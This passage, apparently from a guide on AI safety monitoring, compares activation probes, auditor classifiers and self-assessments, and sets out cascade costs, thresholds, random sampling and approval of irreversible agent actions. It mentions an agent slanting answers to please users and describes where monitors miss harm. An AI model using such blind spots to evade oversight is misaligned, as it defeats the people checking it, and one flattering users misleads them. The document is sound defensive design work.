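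If the developer has access to the weights, an activation probe is a better complement to the auditor. It needs no extra language-model call and adds almost no delay, and the result from Cunningham and colleagues suggests that its errors overlap less with those of an external classifier. The developer can run the probe on every action, have a different model judge the irreversible ones, and let either block an action. If the harm rarely shows in the text, as when an agent slants its answers to please the user, an observer role may complement the auditor better than a probe.

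A developer who releases a new agent every week and can't reset the probe's threshold each time should drop the probe, because its false positive rate can change severalfold without warning. A joint test of the auditor and the probe could also give a reason to drop it. For example, the auditor might miss 40 harmful actions in the test, of which the probe catches 4. If lowering the auditor's threshold would catch 10 of the 40 for the same number of extra false alarms, the developer should do that instead of using the probe.

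For a high-volume chat service, the main concern is the computation needed to process every exchange twice. At ten million exchanges a day, a probe that escalates 5.5% of them, the share in Anthropic's production test, would send 550,000 to a separate classifier. The service can use this cascade to block a few very dangerous kinds of answer and run a self-assessment in the background to find accounts with a pattern of misuse.

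This cascade misses anything that either the probe or the separate classifier misses, as happens when both judges must agree, so the probe needs a low threshold. The service should also send the classifier a random sample of the exchanges the probe clears. Sampling one in a thousand would add about 9,450 calls a day and show how much the probe lets through.

If the chat model gains tools that can spend money or delete files, the service should require a separate auditor to approve each such action before it runs, as in the coding agent. If the random sample shows that the self-assessments cleared conversations the separate classifier found seriously harmful, the service should stop relying on them for screening. A service with only a few thousand exchanges a day could send them all to the classifier, because a cascade would hardly save enough to justify the work of maintaining it.
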